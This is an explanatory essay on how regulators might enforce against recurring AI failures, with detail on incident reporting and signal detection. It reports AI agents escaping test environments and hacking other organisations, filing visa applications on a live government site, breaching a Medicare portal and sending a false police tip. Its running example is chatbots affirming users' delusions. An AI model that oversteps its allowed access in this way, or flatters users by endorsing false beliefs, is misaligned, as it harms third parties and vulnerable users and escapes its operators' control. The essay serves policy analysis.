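# Starting AI Enforcement with Specific Recurring Failures

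## What it means to start from a specific failure

In AI enforcement, public authorities investigate companies over their artificial intelligence systems and make those that have broken the law change their practices. Most of these authorities are small or new to the subject, while the products they oversee reach hundreds of millions of people. Each case they open means leaving several others unopened, so they have to choose carefully where to begin.

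In the European Union, for example, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, has had the power to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use this power had 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38. On either figure, a few dozen people oversee the whole industry. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

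An office of that size could open its first case by asking why these chatbots keep affirming users' delusions, or by asking whether the models are too dangerous. For the first question, investigators know roughly what to collect: conversations in which a user voiced a delusional belief, the chatbot's replies, the dates on which the developer changed the model, complaints, and whatever the company's staff wrote about the pattern. The second question may well be more important, but that inquiry is much harder to finish because investigators must first decide what danger means, to whom, how likely it has to be, and what document or test would settle the matter.

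Affirmed delusions are a *failure class*, a group of incidents in which AI systems go wrong in the same recognisable way, defined closely enough that someone can count them. The worry that a model is too dangerous is a *capability concern*, a concern about what a model could do or enable, whether or not it has done so. The "systemic risks" on the European Commission's list are mostly capability concerns, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. A *narrow case* investigates one failure class, while a *broad inquiry* investigates a developer's models, safeguards or safety management as a whole. Many investigations fall between the two. The Commission's investigation into the social network X is nearer the narrow end. It opened in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with the Grok tool appeared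 on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The condition that incidents can be counted is harder to meet than it sounds. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applies that rate to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people a week. That is an estimate of people at risk, but an agency investigating affirmed delusions would want to know how often the chatbot affirmed them. Hilbert adds that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every reported total is a minimum.

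Enforcement applies an existing duty to a particular company, based on evidence of what the company or its product did. Rulemaking creates a new duty for a whole industry, before anyone has proved anything against a given firm. Licensing requires companies to get permission before they sell. In a private lawsuit, an injured person or a bereaved family chooses the defendant and seeks damages. Hilbert mentions dozens of suits that link psychotic breakdowns and suicides to AI chatbots. An agency may learn a lot from such suits, but it does not choose them, and the plaintiffs can sue over a single injury without showing that the failure recurs.

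### Who can open a case, and what they can order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest remit in the United States, policing unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. It usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can compel documents, written answers and testimony before the FTC sues anyone. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. If it finds a violation, it can seek an order against the practice or negotiate a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts duties, often with outside monitoring. It can generally win civil penalties only from a company that has broken an earlier order or a specific rule, or that had formal notice that the practice was unlawful. A first case about a new kind of chatbot failure is therefore more likely to end in duties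 than in a fine.

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. Most can issue investigative demands and ask a court for an injunction. They also act in large numbers. According to Hilbert, attorneys general from more than 41 states have taken action in the litigation over social media and young people.

Sector agencies tend to have stronger remedies but narrower jurisdiction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand records from a carmaker and order a recall for a safety defect, including one in driving software. The Food and Drug Administration has comparable authority over software that counts as a medical device. Neither agency has obvious authority over a general-purpose chatbot that affirms a user's delusions, unless the company sells it for treatment.

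The European powers reach further into the model itself. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, as Christoph explains, the AI Office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance records. If those leave questions open, or if an independent scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model through a programming interface or its source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which comes close to an American consent order. The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers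 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of these statutes suit narrow cases, while others suit broader concerns about capabilities. FTC law concerns a practice and the consumers it misled or injured, so it suits a narrow case. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the ground for ordering a developer to reduce a risk is an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A capability concern easily fits that wording even without an incident, but affirmed delusions fit it less obviously, however often they recur.

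National regulators in the EU, called market surveillance authorities in the Act, oversee AI systems, meaning the products built on models. The European Commission lists their powers as including access to documents, data sets and source code, corrective measures and penalties. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, they can also have a system withdrawn or recalled. Much of this has yet to take effect. Help Net Security gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on high-risk systems, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

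### Picking problems and fixing them

The theory behind the narrow start comes mainly from Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches public management at Harvard and has trained regulators for some thirty years. In *The Regulatory Craft*, Sparrow summarized it as "pick important problems and fix them". A 1995 version from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, shown in Sparrow's lecture slides (2012), also included "then tell everybody". An agency that stops judging itself by its number of inspections needs something else to report to justify its budget, and a measured fall in a named harm is about the best result it could report.

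Sparrow, in the later book *The Character of Harms*, places a problem between a single incident and a general class of harm such as "air pollution" or "motor vehicle accidents". One example is the baby-walker. In the early 1990s, American emergency departments saw about 25,000 walker injuries a year, many of them from falls down stairs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission accepted that it could not justify a ban, so it worked towards a revised voluntary standard, with design changes that made a walker less likely to tip once a wheel had gone over the edge of a stair. By 2005, injuries had fallen to 2,600 a year. Affirmed delusions are a problem at about the same level, broader than a single case but narrower than "AI harm".

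Sparrow chose these examples because they worked, and two injury totals a decade or more apart cannot show how much of the fall in injuries the new standard caused. Manufacturers also adopted the baby-walker standard voluntarily, without a ban. In another of the book's cases, Florida's environmental agency dealt with 94 violations by lakeside property owners who had filled in shoreline or stripped its plants. It settled 90 through voluntary restoration and four through enforcement. So the theory supports choosing a specific problem, but it does not show that a formal investigation is the best way to fix one. In 1998, staff at the same agency drew up ten reasons why problem-solving was "impossible", one of which was that colleagues dismissed it as a soft alternative to enforcement. They also complained that it had no budget or legislative mandate.

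Most agencies don't organise their work around specific failures. Sparrow contrasts that approach with running programmes and processes, such as inspection schedules or complaints lines, that each address a whole class of harm. Organising by statute is similar. If one team handles advertising claims, another children's privacy and a third data security, cases of AI affirming users' delusions will be split among several teams or handled by none. Organising by company is probably more tempting in AI, where a handful of developers dominate. Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, describes regulators who score firms for riskiness and inspect the highest-scoring ones first, but this ranking doesn't establish what inspectors should look for. In a 2023 talk reported in ANZSOG's *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (2023), Sparrow distinguished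 targeting, such as sending thousands of inspections to hospitals because they are dangerous workplaces, from working on a problem such as back injuries among nurses, which a team could organise around and perhaps reduce significantly within a year or two.

The method also sets the order of work. Someone nominates a problem, and a project team then defines it precisely, decides how to measure it, develops a response, carries it out and closes the project. Sparrow insists that the team choose the measure before the response, because a team that picks its solution first will be tempted to measure whether it carried out the plan rather than whether the problem shrank. For affirmed delusions, an agency might measure the share of test conversations in which a chatbot endorses the false belief, and take a baseline reading before it discusses any change with the company. Closing projects is equally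 important. Sparrow advises agencies to close them about as fast as they open them, and to return a problem to ordinary monitoring once it has shrunk by, say, 90 per cent.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of legislation in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, arguing that regulation should target use cases and impacts instead of the technical specification of AI systems. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help to screen job applicants, and these uses carry different risks. A rule for the model itself has to rest on what these uses share, such as model size and computing power. Those properties are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, and Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope and shallow in substance. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) likewise conclude in *Mapping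 AI Policy* that policymakers intervene more effectively the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

Both papers are mainly about designing rules, so they support narrow enforcement only by analogy. A use is also a looser category than a failure class. Companion chatbots, for example, are one use, but several unrelated failures can occur within it. A case that begins with one use may also extend beyond it. If a model agrees too readily because of how its developer trained it, the same fault may appear in every product built on that model.

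### What supporters and critics claim

Supporters argue first that a small team can finish a narrow case because the evidence is limited and the end is measurable. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support. They explain that general-purpose models are hard to evaluate because, without a set task, an evaluator has no clear target or natural scope, and the results are difficult to reproduce. A well-defined failure class would give the evaluator at least a clear target. The supporters' argument would fail if defining and counting the failure required as much access and expertise as a broad inquiry.

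Supporters also expect a narrow case to hold up better in court, since the agency can point to one practice, the people it hurt and an order that fits. This is harder with chatbots than with faulty car parts, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, and a developer can argue that an order about what a chatbot says regulates speech.

Starting from specific failures is also meant to make enforcement more politically neutral, because an agency that follows the incident count has less room to go after companies its political superiors dislike. But someone still decides which failures to count. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that it is extraordinarily difficult to define "false" or "misleading" in a consistent and apolitical way, and a failure class built on either word would raise the same dispute. Sparrow asks agencies who picks their problems, from what list, and where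 they have written down the criteria. An agency with no good answers could be just as partisan in a narrow case as in a broad one.

Critics object that the work would never end. Sparrow says that a general class of harm contains "tens or hundreds" of varieties, and an agency that closes a few cases a year could fall further behind with every new product. A fix may also cause only *displacement*, where the suppressed failure returns in another form, product or setting. Whether that happens often, and whether a series of narrow cases leads to anything more general, are empirical questions.

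The other main objection is that this approach misses harms that have not yet happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan calls it the first documented case of its kind, so a month earlier an agency that waited for failures to recur would have had no recurring failure to work on. McNeil reports that within days Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, which gave such an agency several cases to count. Supporters can reply that a regulator may count precursors as well as disasters. Sparrow gives the example of Dutch rail authorities, who found that a train had illegally passed a red signal before nearly every derailment and collision, and made these violations their project. This works only if a serious harm has a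 precursor that recurs and that somebody records.

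## Finding and counting recurring failures

An agency can't tell from one complaint whether a failure recurs. A report that a chatbot agreed with a man who believed his neighbours were poisoning him might describe a joke, a one-off answer, or the fortieth case of a problem the developer already knows about. Drug and vehicle regulators therefore pool reports and look for pairings of product and failure that appear more often than expected from the rest of the data. Such a pairing, called a *signal*, justifies a closer look but does not prove a defect.

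### Where the reports come from

User complaints are the least expensive evidence of failures for an agency to collect. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, by Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) holds about two million complaint records dating from 1995 to October 2025. Vehicle owners submit them voluntarily, with a free-text account and the make, model and component. But complaint data will undercount failures that feel like good service at the time. Drivers usually know when an engine has stalled, whereas someone whose delusion a chatbot has affirmed may have liked the answer. If anyone complains, it may be a sister or spouse who never saw the conversation.

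Companies see much more than their users do, but an agency learns of a failure only if the company looks for it, finds it and decides to report it. Each step can take weeks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) gives two more examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

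Field data records how a product behaves in ordinary use. For cars that means warranty claims and repair records, and for chatbots it means conversation logs. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania is a figure of this type. Logs have an advantage over every other input because they show how many conversations went well. But the company holds them, and they contain a lot of private information. Finding the failure in them also requires a classifier, which will make errors, and a company that never builds one has no count to hand over.

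Public incident databases draw on a wider range of companies. The AI Incident Database collects mainly press reports under numbered incidents, and the OECD's monitor scans the news automatically. Both help identify kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but they are much less useful for measuring how often a failure happens, because news editors may stop running stories about chatbots and delusions after the first few.

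Near misses are the remaining input, and potentially the most useful for severe harms. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a near miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A control incident is, roughly, an AI agent overstepping its operator's limits without anyone telling it to. Hoefer argues that near misses can show investigators what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. But a company records a near miss only if its monitoring catches it, so of two equally safe developers, the one with better monitoring will file more reports and look less safe.

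Companies also have no shared rules for what goes into a report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that no standards yet exist for AI incidents or for the analysis that should follow them. One developer might log a long delusional conversation as a single incident, another might log each bad reply, and a third might log nothing because the user never complained. An agency would learn little from adding these counts together.

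### The drug-safety calculation

Drug regulators have worked for decades with reports that are about as messy. Doctors and patients report only a fraction of side effects, and nobody knows exactly how many people took each medicine. Analysts therefore ask what share of one drug's reports concern a particular reaction, and compare it with the share for all other drugs. The same calculation works for AI assistants. It needs four counts:

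| | Reports of this failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| This assistant | a | b |
| All other assistants | c | d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

A ratio of 1 means the failure makes up the same share of reports for this assistant as for the others. Evans, Waller and Davis, who published the method in 2001 using British drug reports, proposed three conditions that analysts still commonly use as a screen: a ratio of at least 2, a chi-square value of at least 4, and at least three cases. The chi-square value measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if product and failure were unrelated. If they were unrelated, chance would produce a value of at least 4 about one time in twenty. The three-case minimum prevents a single odd report about a rarely used product from raising an alarm.

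In an invented example, an agency has 2,000 reports about one assistant, of which 40 concern affirmed delusions, and 18,000 reports about all other assistants, of which 60 do. So a is 40, b is 1,960, c is 60 and d is 17,940. The assistant's share is 40/2,000, or 2%, and the share for the others is 60/18,000, or about 0.33%, so the ratio is 6.

With N for the total number of reports, here 20,000, the chi-square value with the usual correction for small samples is

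N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)]

which comes to about 97. Put more simply, the failure accounts for 100 of the 20,000 reports, so an assistant with a tenth of all reports should have about 10 of them, and this one has 40. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio runs from roughly 4 to 9. All three conditions are met with room to spare, and an analyst would pass the pairing on to someone who can read the 40 reports.

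It is important to read the reports behind each signal because many signals from the screen don't reveal a new problem. Evans and colleagues followed up 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. Users' existing conditions can also produce misleading signals about AI. If people in distress are drawn to a particular companion chatbot, reports about it will describe more delusions even if it handles them no worse than its rivals do.

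The result of the arithmetic also changes easily. The table below changes one thing at a time in the same example, while the assistants behave exactly as before.

| What changes | This assistant | All others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 2,000 | 60 of 18,000 | 6.0 |
| A news story about this assistant brings in 60 more reports of the failure | 100 of 2,060 | 60 of 18,000 | 14.6 |
| A news story about a rival brings in 300 more reports of the failure | 40 of 2,000 | 360 of 18,300 | 1.0 |
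| 30 of the 40 reports turn out to be duplicates | 10 of 1,970 | 60 of 18,000 | 1.5 |

Publicity can therefore inflate a signal or erase it. An erased signal is easier to miss, since an analyst who sees a ratio of 1 has no reason to investigate. Dating each report by when the conversation took place, rather than when the complaint arrived, helps a little. Duplicates are a bigger problem for chatbots than for cars because a viral screenshot has no equivalent of a car's identification number. Forty people can submit the same alarming exchange in good faith. Removing the duplicates in the last row takes the pairing below the thresholds for both the ratio and chi-square.

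The formula also leaves out the amount of use. Suppose the assistant has 50 million weekly users and its rivals together have another 50 million. The assistant then has 0.8 reports of affirmed delusions per million users, compared with 1.2 for its rivals. Its ratio is still 6, because its users complain so little about everything else. The ratio measures how prominent a failure is among a product's complaints, and if an agency published it as a measure of danger, the company would be right to object. To turn the signal into a rate, the agency needs usage figures, which it will usually have to get from the developer.

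The method also misses failures that every product shares at the same rate, because it compares one product with the rest and such failures give a ratio of 1. This limitation matters more for AI than for medicine. If all the main assistants affirm delusions because their developers trained them in similar ways to please users, the screen won't flag any of them. An agency could address this by comparing an assistant's failure rate with its own past rate, or by running test conversations and checking the failure rate against a fixed limit.

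Monitoring at scale also produces false alarms. An agency that tracks 50 assistants and 100 kinds of failure has 5,000 pairings to test. Chance alone could push about a hundred of them over the chi-square threshold in the worrying direction, although the other two conditions would remove many. An assistant is also less stable than a pill. Its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year under the same brand name, so pooled reports can mix a version that fails often with one that has already been fixed.

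### How the vehicle regulator screens complaints

NHTSA relies more on expert judgment than on a formula. Jones and colleagues describe investigators weighing complaints, information from manufacturers and technical analysis case by case, in a process that was never designed to monitor every make and model continuously for statistical warning signs. Experts can recognise a dangerous failure from a handful of complaints that no statistical threshold would flag, but they can also wrongly dismiss a real one.

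General Motors' ignition switch is the best-known example. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. In 2007 NHTSA screeners proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in two of the affected models. A review panel declined because it saw no clear trend, and the recalls did not come until 2014. The fault was hard to find partly because the reports described the air bags, not the ignition. Chatbot complaints will have the same problem, since users report what happened to them and don't know which change in training caused it.

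Jones and colleagues tested whether statistics would have done better. Popular cars attract more complaints whatever their quality, so by raw count the Honda Accord's engine looks more likely to fail than the Land Rover Discovery's. To correct for this, they calculate each vehicle's share of all complaints about a component, and that component's share of complaints overall. From these proportions they build an indicator based on Cohen's d, a standard measure of how large a difference is, and test in rolling 180-day windows whether it has risen above its historical norm. A sustained rise counts as an event. This adds the comparison over time that the basic PRR lacks.

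The method flagged 19 of the 24 vehicles in the ignition-switch recalls, on average 7.43 years before the recall. According to Jones and colleagues, 62% of these events fell between 2001 and 2007, when GM knew about the defect internally but had not acted. This timing is the most persuasive part of the result because it suggests that owners were noticing the same thing as the company's engineers, not just reacting to recall news.

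This is still only one defect, which the researchers chose knowing the outcome. They acknowledge that most of their events have no confirmed answer to check against, that many recalls happen without any rise in complaints, and that many rises never lead to a recall. Most of the researchers also work for a company, DrivePulse, so an independent replication would be useful. The method produced 15,490 events from NHTSA complaints over about 29 years, or more than 500 a year, and half of the events were based on eight complaints or fewer. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff could not properly review ten new alarms a week. It would need to rank them, probably by severity and by how many people use the product, which would again require judgment.

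Posts on two car-repair forums added only 321 events. Those forums were small, and people discuss chatbots online far more than any particular gearbox, so an AI agency might find more events this way. But Jones and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a large volume of complaints lengthened the time between discovering a defect and recalling the vehicle.

AI developers know the exact day each new version went live, which should make early warning easier. If reports of an AI affirming users' delusions double in the two weeks after an update and fall again when the developer withdraws it, an agency learns more than it could from a year of pooled complaints. To make this comparison, the agency needs only the dates and a steady supply of reports.

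### What developers now have to report

That steady supply does not exist yet. The reporting duties that governments have created since 2025 mostly concern rare and grave events:

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
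| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| White House task force demand, October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | No stated penalty |

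The California definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the agent breakouts of 2026 has clearly met this definition. Affirmed delusions fall far short of it, so a developer could count half a million of them in a month without having to report any to California.

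The EU's definition of a serious incident is slightly broader. It includes incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a suicide after a chatbot affirmed someone's delusions for months might qualify. The thousands of similar conversations that ended without visible injury would not. The boundary is uncertain even for breakouts. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the company had to. Non-binding Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Article 73 will separately require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators, but it will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start.

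On paper, the US federal demand is the broadest of all. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, announced that notification was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also didn't define "incident", which read literally could include every bad answer, though nobody can have intended that.

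Its legal basis is also weak. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, had found no general federal duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Listed companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But if a company discovers something alarming in testing, and no data leaks and no investor or consumer is harmed, it may have no clear duty to disclose it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. NIST, NSA and CISA listed "Notify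 Government" among their recommended practices, which are voluntary.

All these duties also set deadlines that start when a company discovers a problem, so the deadlines put no pressure on it to discover one. In the Philadelphia case, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the false tip, so even a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that part.

Some failures go unreported because of who has the duty to report them. Matias and Zhang object that New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, although the risk from an AI agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer see what goes wrong, and the businesses that run the model have no duty to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

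For an agency that wants to start from recurring failures, the biggest omission is frequent, low-severity failures. An affirmed delusion, an invented legal citation or a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist catches seldom counts as an incident on its own, though together such failures may do more harm than the events that do count. Without reports of them, the agency also can't use a proportional reporting ratio (PRR), because it requires a large background of ordinary reports for comparison, which a file of a dozen near-catastrophes can't provide.

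Older regulators handle this by collecting both prompt reports of serious incidents and routine periodic data. An American drug company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, and it reports less urgent ones in periodic batches. Large carmakers give NHTSA quarterly counts of injury claims, warranty claims and complaints. The AI laws require prompt incident reports but not the periodic data. A quarterly table of flagged conversations per million, split by failure and model version, would be far more useful than an incident report for finding a first case. Until such a table is required, an agency can get these figures only by demanding them from a particular company, and it needs some idea of what is wrong to justify the demand.

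### Candour and punishment

More reporting duties won't help much if the reports are evasive. A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want this same information to prove what the company knew and when. The company's lawyers will also recognize this, and they can delay the report until the internal investigation is complete or cut it until it is accurate but no longer useful. Matias and Zhang likewise warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

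Staying silent is also risky, though, because the FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents its product's safety by concealing known weaknesses, as Merken and Scarcella note. That risk gives a company a weaker incentive to disclose failures that are less likely to be discovered, and a subtle pattern in private conversations is less likely to be discovered than an attack on another firm's servers.

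In October the leaders of the US government's task force warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Within five weeks, on 12 November, officials from the same task force recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer, because fear of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) cites an unnamed official for the recommendation and presents it as a turnaround in the treatment of AI developers.

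It is less clear that developers would benefit. The meeting was not public, and the closest thing to a first-hand account is Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which is based on a statement from an administration spokesperson. It reports that officials discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Standards for AI developers to report safety incidents were a separate item. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, also describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks if they report voluntarily and in good faith. On these accounts, a power company that reports being hacked would get some protection, but the developer of a chatbot that affirms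 delusions would get none, because it has no cyberattack to report.

Even on a generous reading, developers still face legal risk. Relief from federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general, who can sue under state law, or the families already in court. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also one of the four officials who lead the task force, and in October his agency sent legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company may reasonably worry about who else will read what it reports to the task force.

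American aviation has had a workable compromise since the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty if the breach was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system would be harder to copy for AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so anyone who follows the industry could guess which company an anonymous report came from.

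An agency that plans to bring narrow cases has to be careful about what it promises companies in return for reporting failures. If it promises only not to use the report itself as evidence, it can still open an investigation, demand the logs and prove the failure independently. But if it promises immunity for the failure, a company can report that its AI system affirmed users' delusions and then let it keep doing so, leaving the agency able to count these failures but not to bring a case over them.

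## Drawing the boundary and choosing the first case

An agency with enough reports must still decide which describe the same failure. It can group them by symptom (what the user saw), by cause (the fault in the product), by setting (where the failure happened and to whom), or by the legal duty the company broke.

The evidence investigators need depends on how the agency groups complaints. Grouping chatbot complaints by symptom might mean collecting every conversation in which a chatbot affirmed a delusion. Grouping them by cause might mean requesting training records and studying everything that follows from training a model to please its users, including praise for unworkable business plans. Grouping them by setting could cover whatever goes wrong when teenagers use companion apps. If the agency starts from a duty not to mislead customers, it needs the company's safety claims and the emails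 that show what the company's staff knew, and it may not have to explain the model's behaviour.

Investigators usually start with symptoms because those are what complaints describe. Two American vehicle investigations that started this way ran into problems, one because a single fault at General Motors produced several symptoms, and the other because a symptom at Toyota had several causes.

### General Motors: one fault, several symptoms

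GM's faulty ignition switch turned too easily from "run" to "accessory", sometimes when the driver's knee hit the key ring. This cut the engine, power steering, power brakes and air bags. The same defect could therefore appear in one report as a stall and in another as a crash in which the air bags did not go off. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

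That audit shows that reports of the fault ended up in different categories. GM filed an employee's account of a stall in March 2005 under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a very similar account from 2007 under "Electrical", and a dealer bulletin about the same problem under "Steering". NHTSA's own contractors put one owner's complaint under headlight switches. Federal rules gave manufacturers 24 codes for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components, so anyone counting a single category would have seen only part of the problem.

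Companies' choice of words also affected what investigators could find. CBS News reported that GM left the word "stall" out of its dealer bulletin because it was a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

In September 2007, a NHTSA screener wrote a proposal that cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The panel that considered it in November treated the crashes as an air bag problem and believed the air bags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator added that the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion had about the same rate of such complaints as similar cars. The panel declined the proposal without recording why. Its questions were reasonable for an air bag problem, but none of them would have led to the ignition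 switch.

A Wisconsin state trooper had already made the connection in February 2007, when the trooper reported that the switch in a wrecked Cobalt was in the accessory position and then found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts that had switched off while moving. GM sent NHTSA the report that June, but neither of the two NHTSA employees who reviewed the file noted the link. A crash investigation that NHTSA had commissioned also raised the possibility, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed it. Another report for the agency mentioned GM's dealer bulletin, yet investigators told a congressional committee that they learned of the bulletin only after the recall, according to HeraldNet's *House panel*.

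The trooper's report was easier to miss at the time than it seems in hindsight, because NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models between 2003 and the recall, and GM sent it about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. Still, the trooper started with one crash and followed the evidence from one category to another, while NHTSA's staff tended to stay within their own categories. One screener, asked about a later Cobalt crash report, told the auditors that he would have noted only issues with engines, power trains or speed control.

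Valukas (2014), a lawyer hired by GM, told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the company's engineers knew the Cobalt was stalling but did not consider it a safety issue. The engineers who examined the car in 2004 and 2005 didn't know that the air bags would fail when the key turned, so GM's committees debated whether a repair was worth the cost.

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. GM's investigators then spent years trying to understand why cars with apparently identical switches had such different crash records before and after the 2008 model year.

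NHTSA concluded that it had not understood how the vehicle's systems affected one another. In 2015 it said that its investigations would routinely consider whether a possible defect was a symptom of a defect in another system, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. An AI agency could make such checks easier by recording each report's symptom, setting, model version and suspected cause separately, so that it can regroup the reports when its theory changes.

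### Toyota: one symptom, several causes

In March 2007, NHTSA opened an investigation into Toyota's Lexus ES350 after five complaints alleging three crashes and seven injuries. The agency found that an all-weather floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, and Toyota recalled 55,000 mats that September. In August 2009, another ES350 crashed in Santee, California, killing people inside. That car had an all-weather mat from a different Lexus model, and a previous driver had already told the dealership about a trapped pedal. NHTSA then told Toyota that the mat recall was insufficient and that the pedal design was also defective. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles in October, and another 2.3 million in January 2010 for a separate defect that could make the pedals stick. The two defects eventually led to recalls of nearly eight million vehicles, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation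 timeline (2019).

By then many people suspected the electronics. At Congress's request, NHTSA brought in NASA engineers, who started from the symptom and counted any acceleration the driver had not intended. They found 9,698 such reports among the 426,911 NHTSA received between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) sorted the reports by explanation, including normal features of the car's design, faults described in service bulletins, mistakes that drivers acknowledged, floor mats and sticking pedals. More than half still described a large throttle opening with no known cause.

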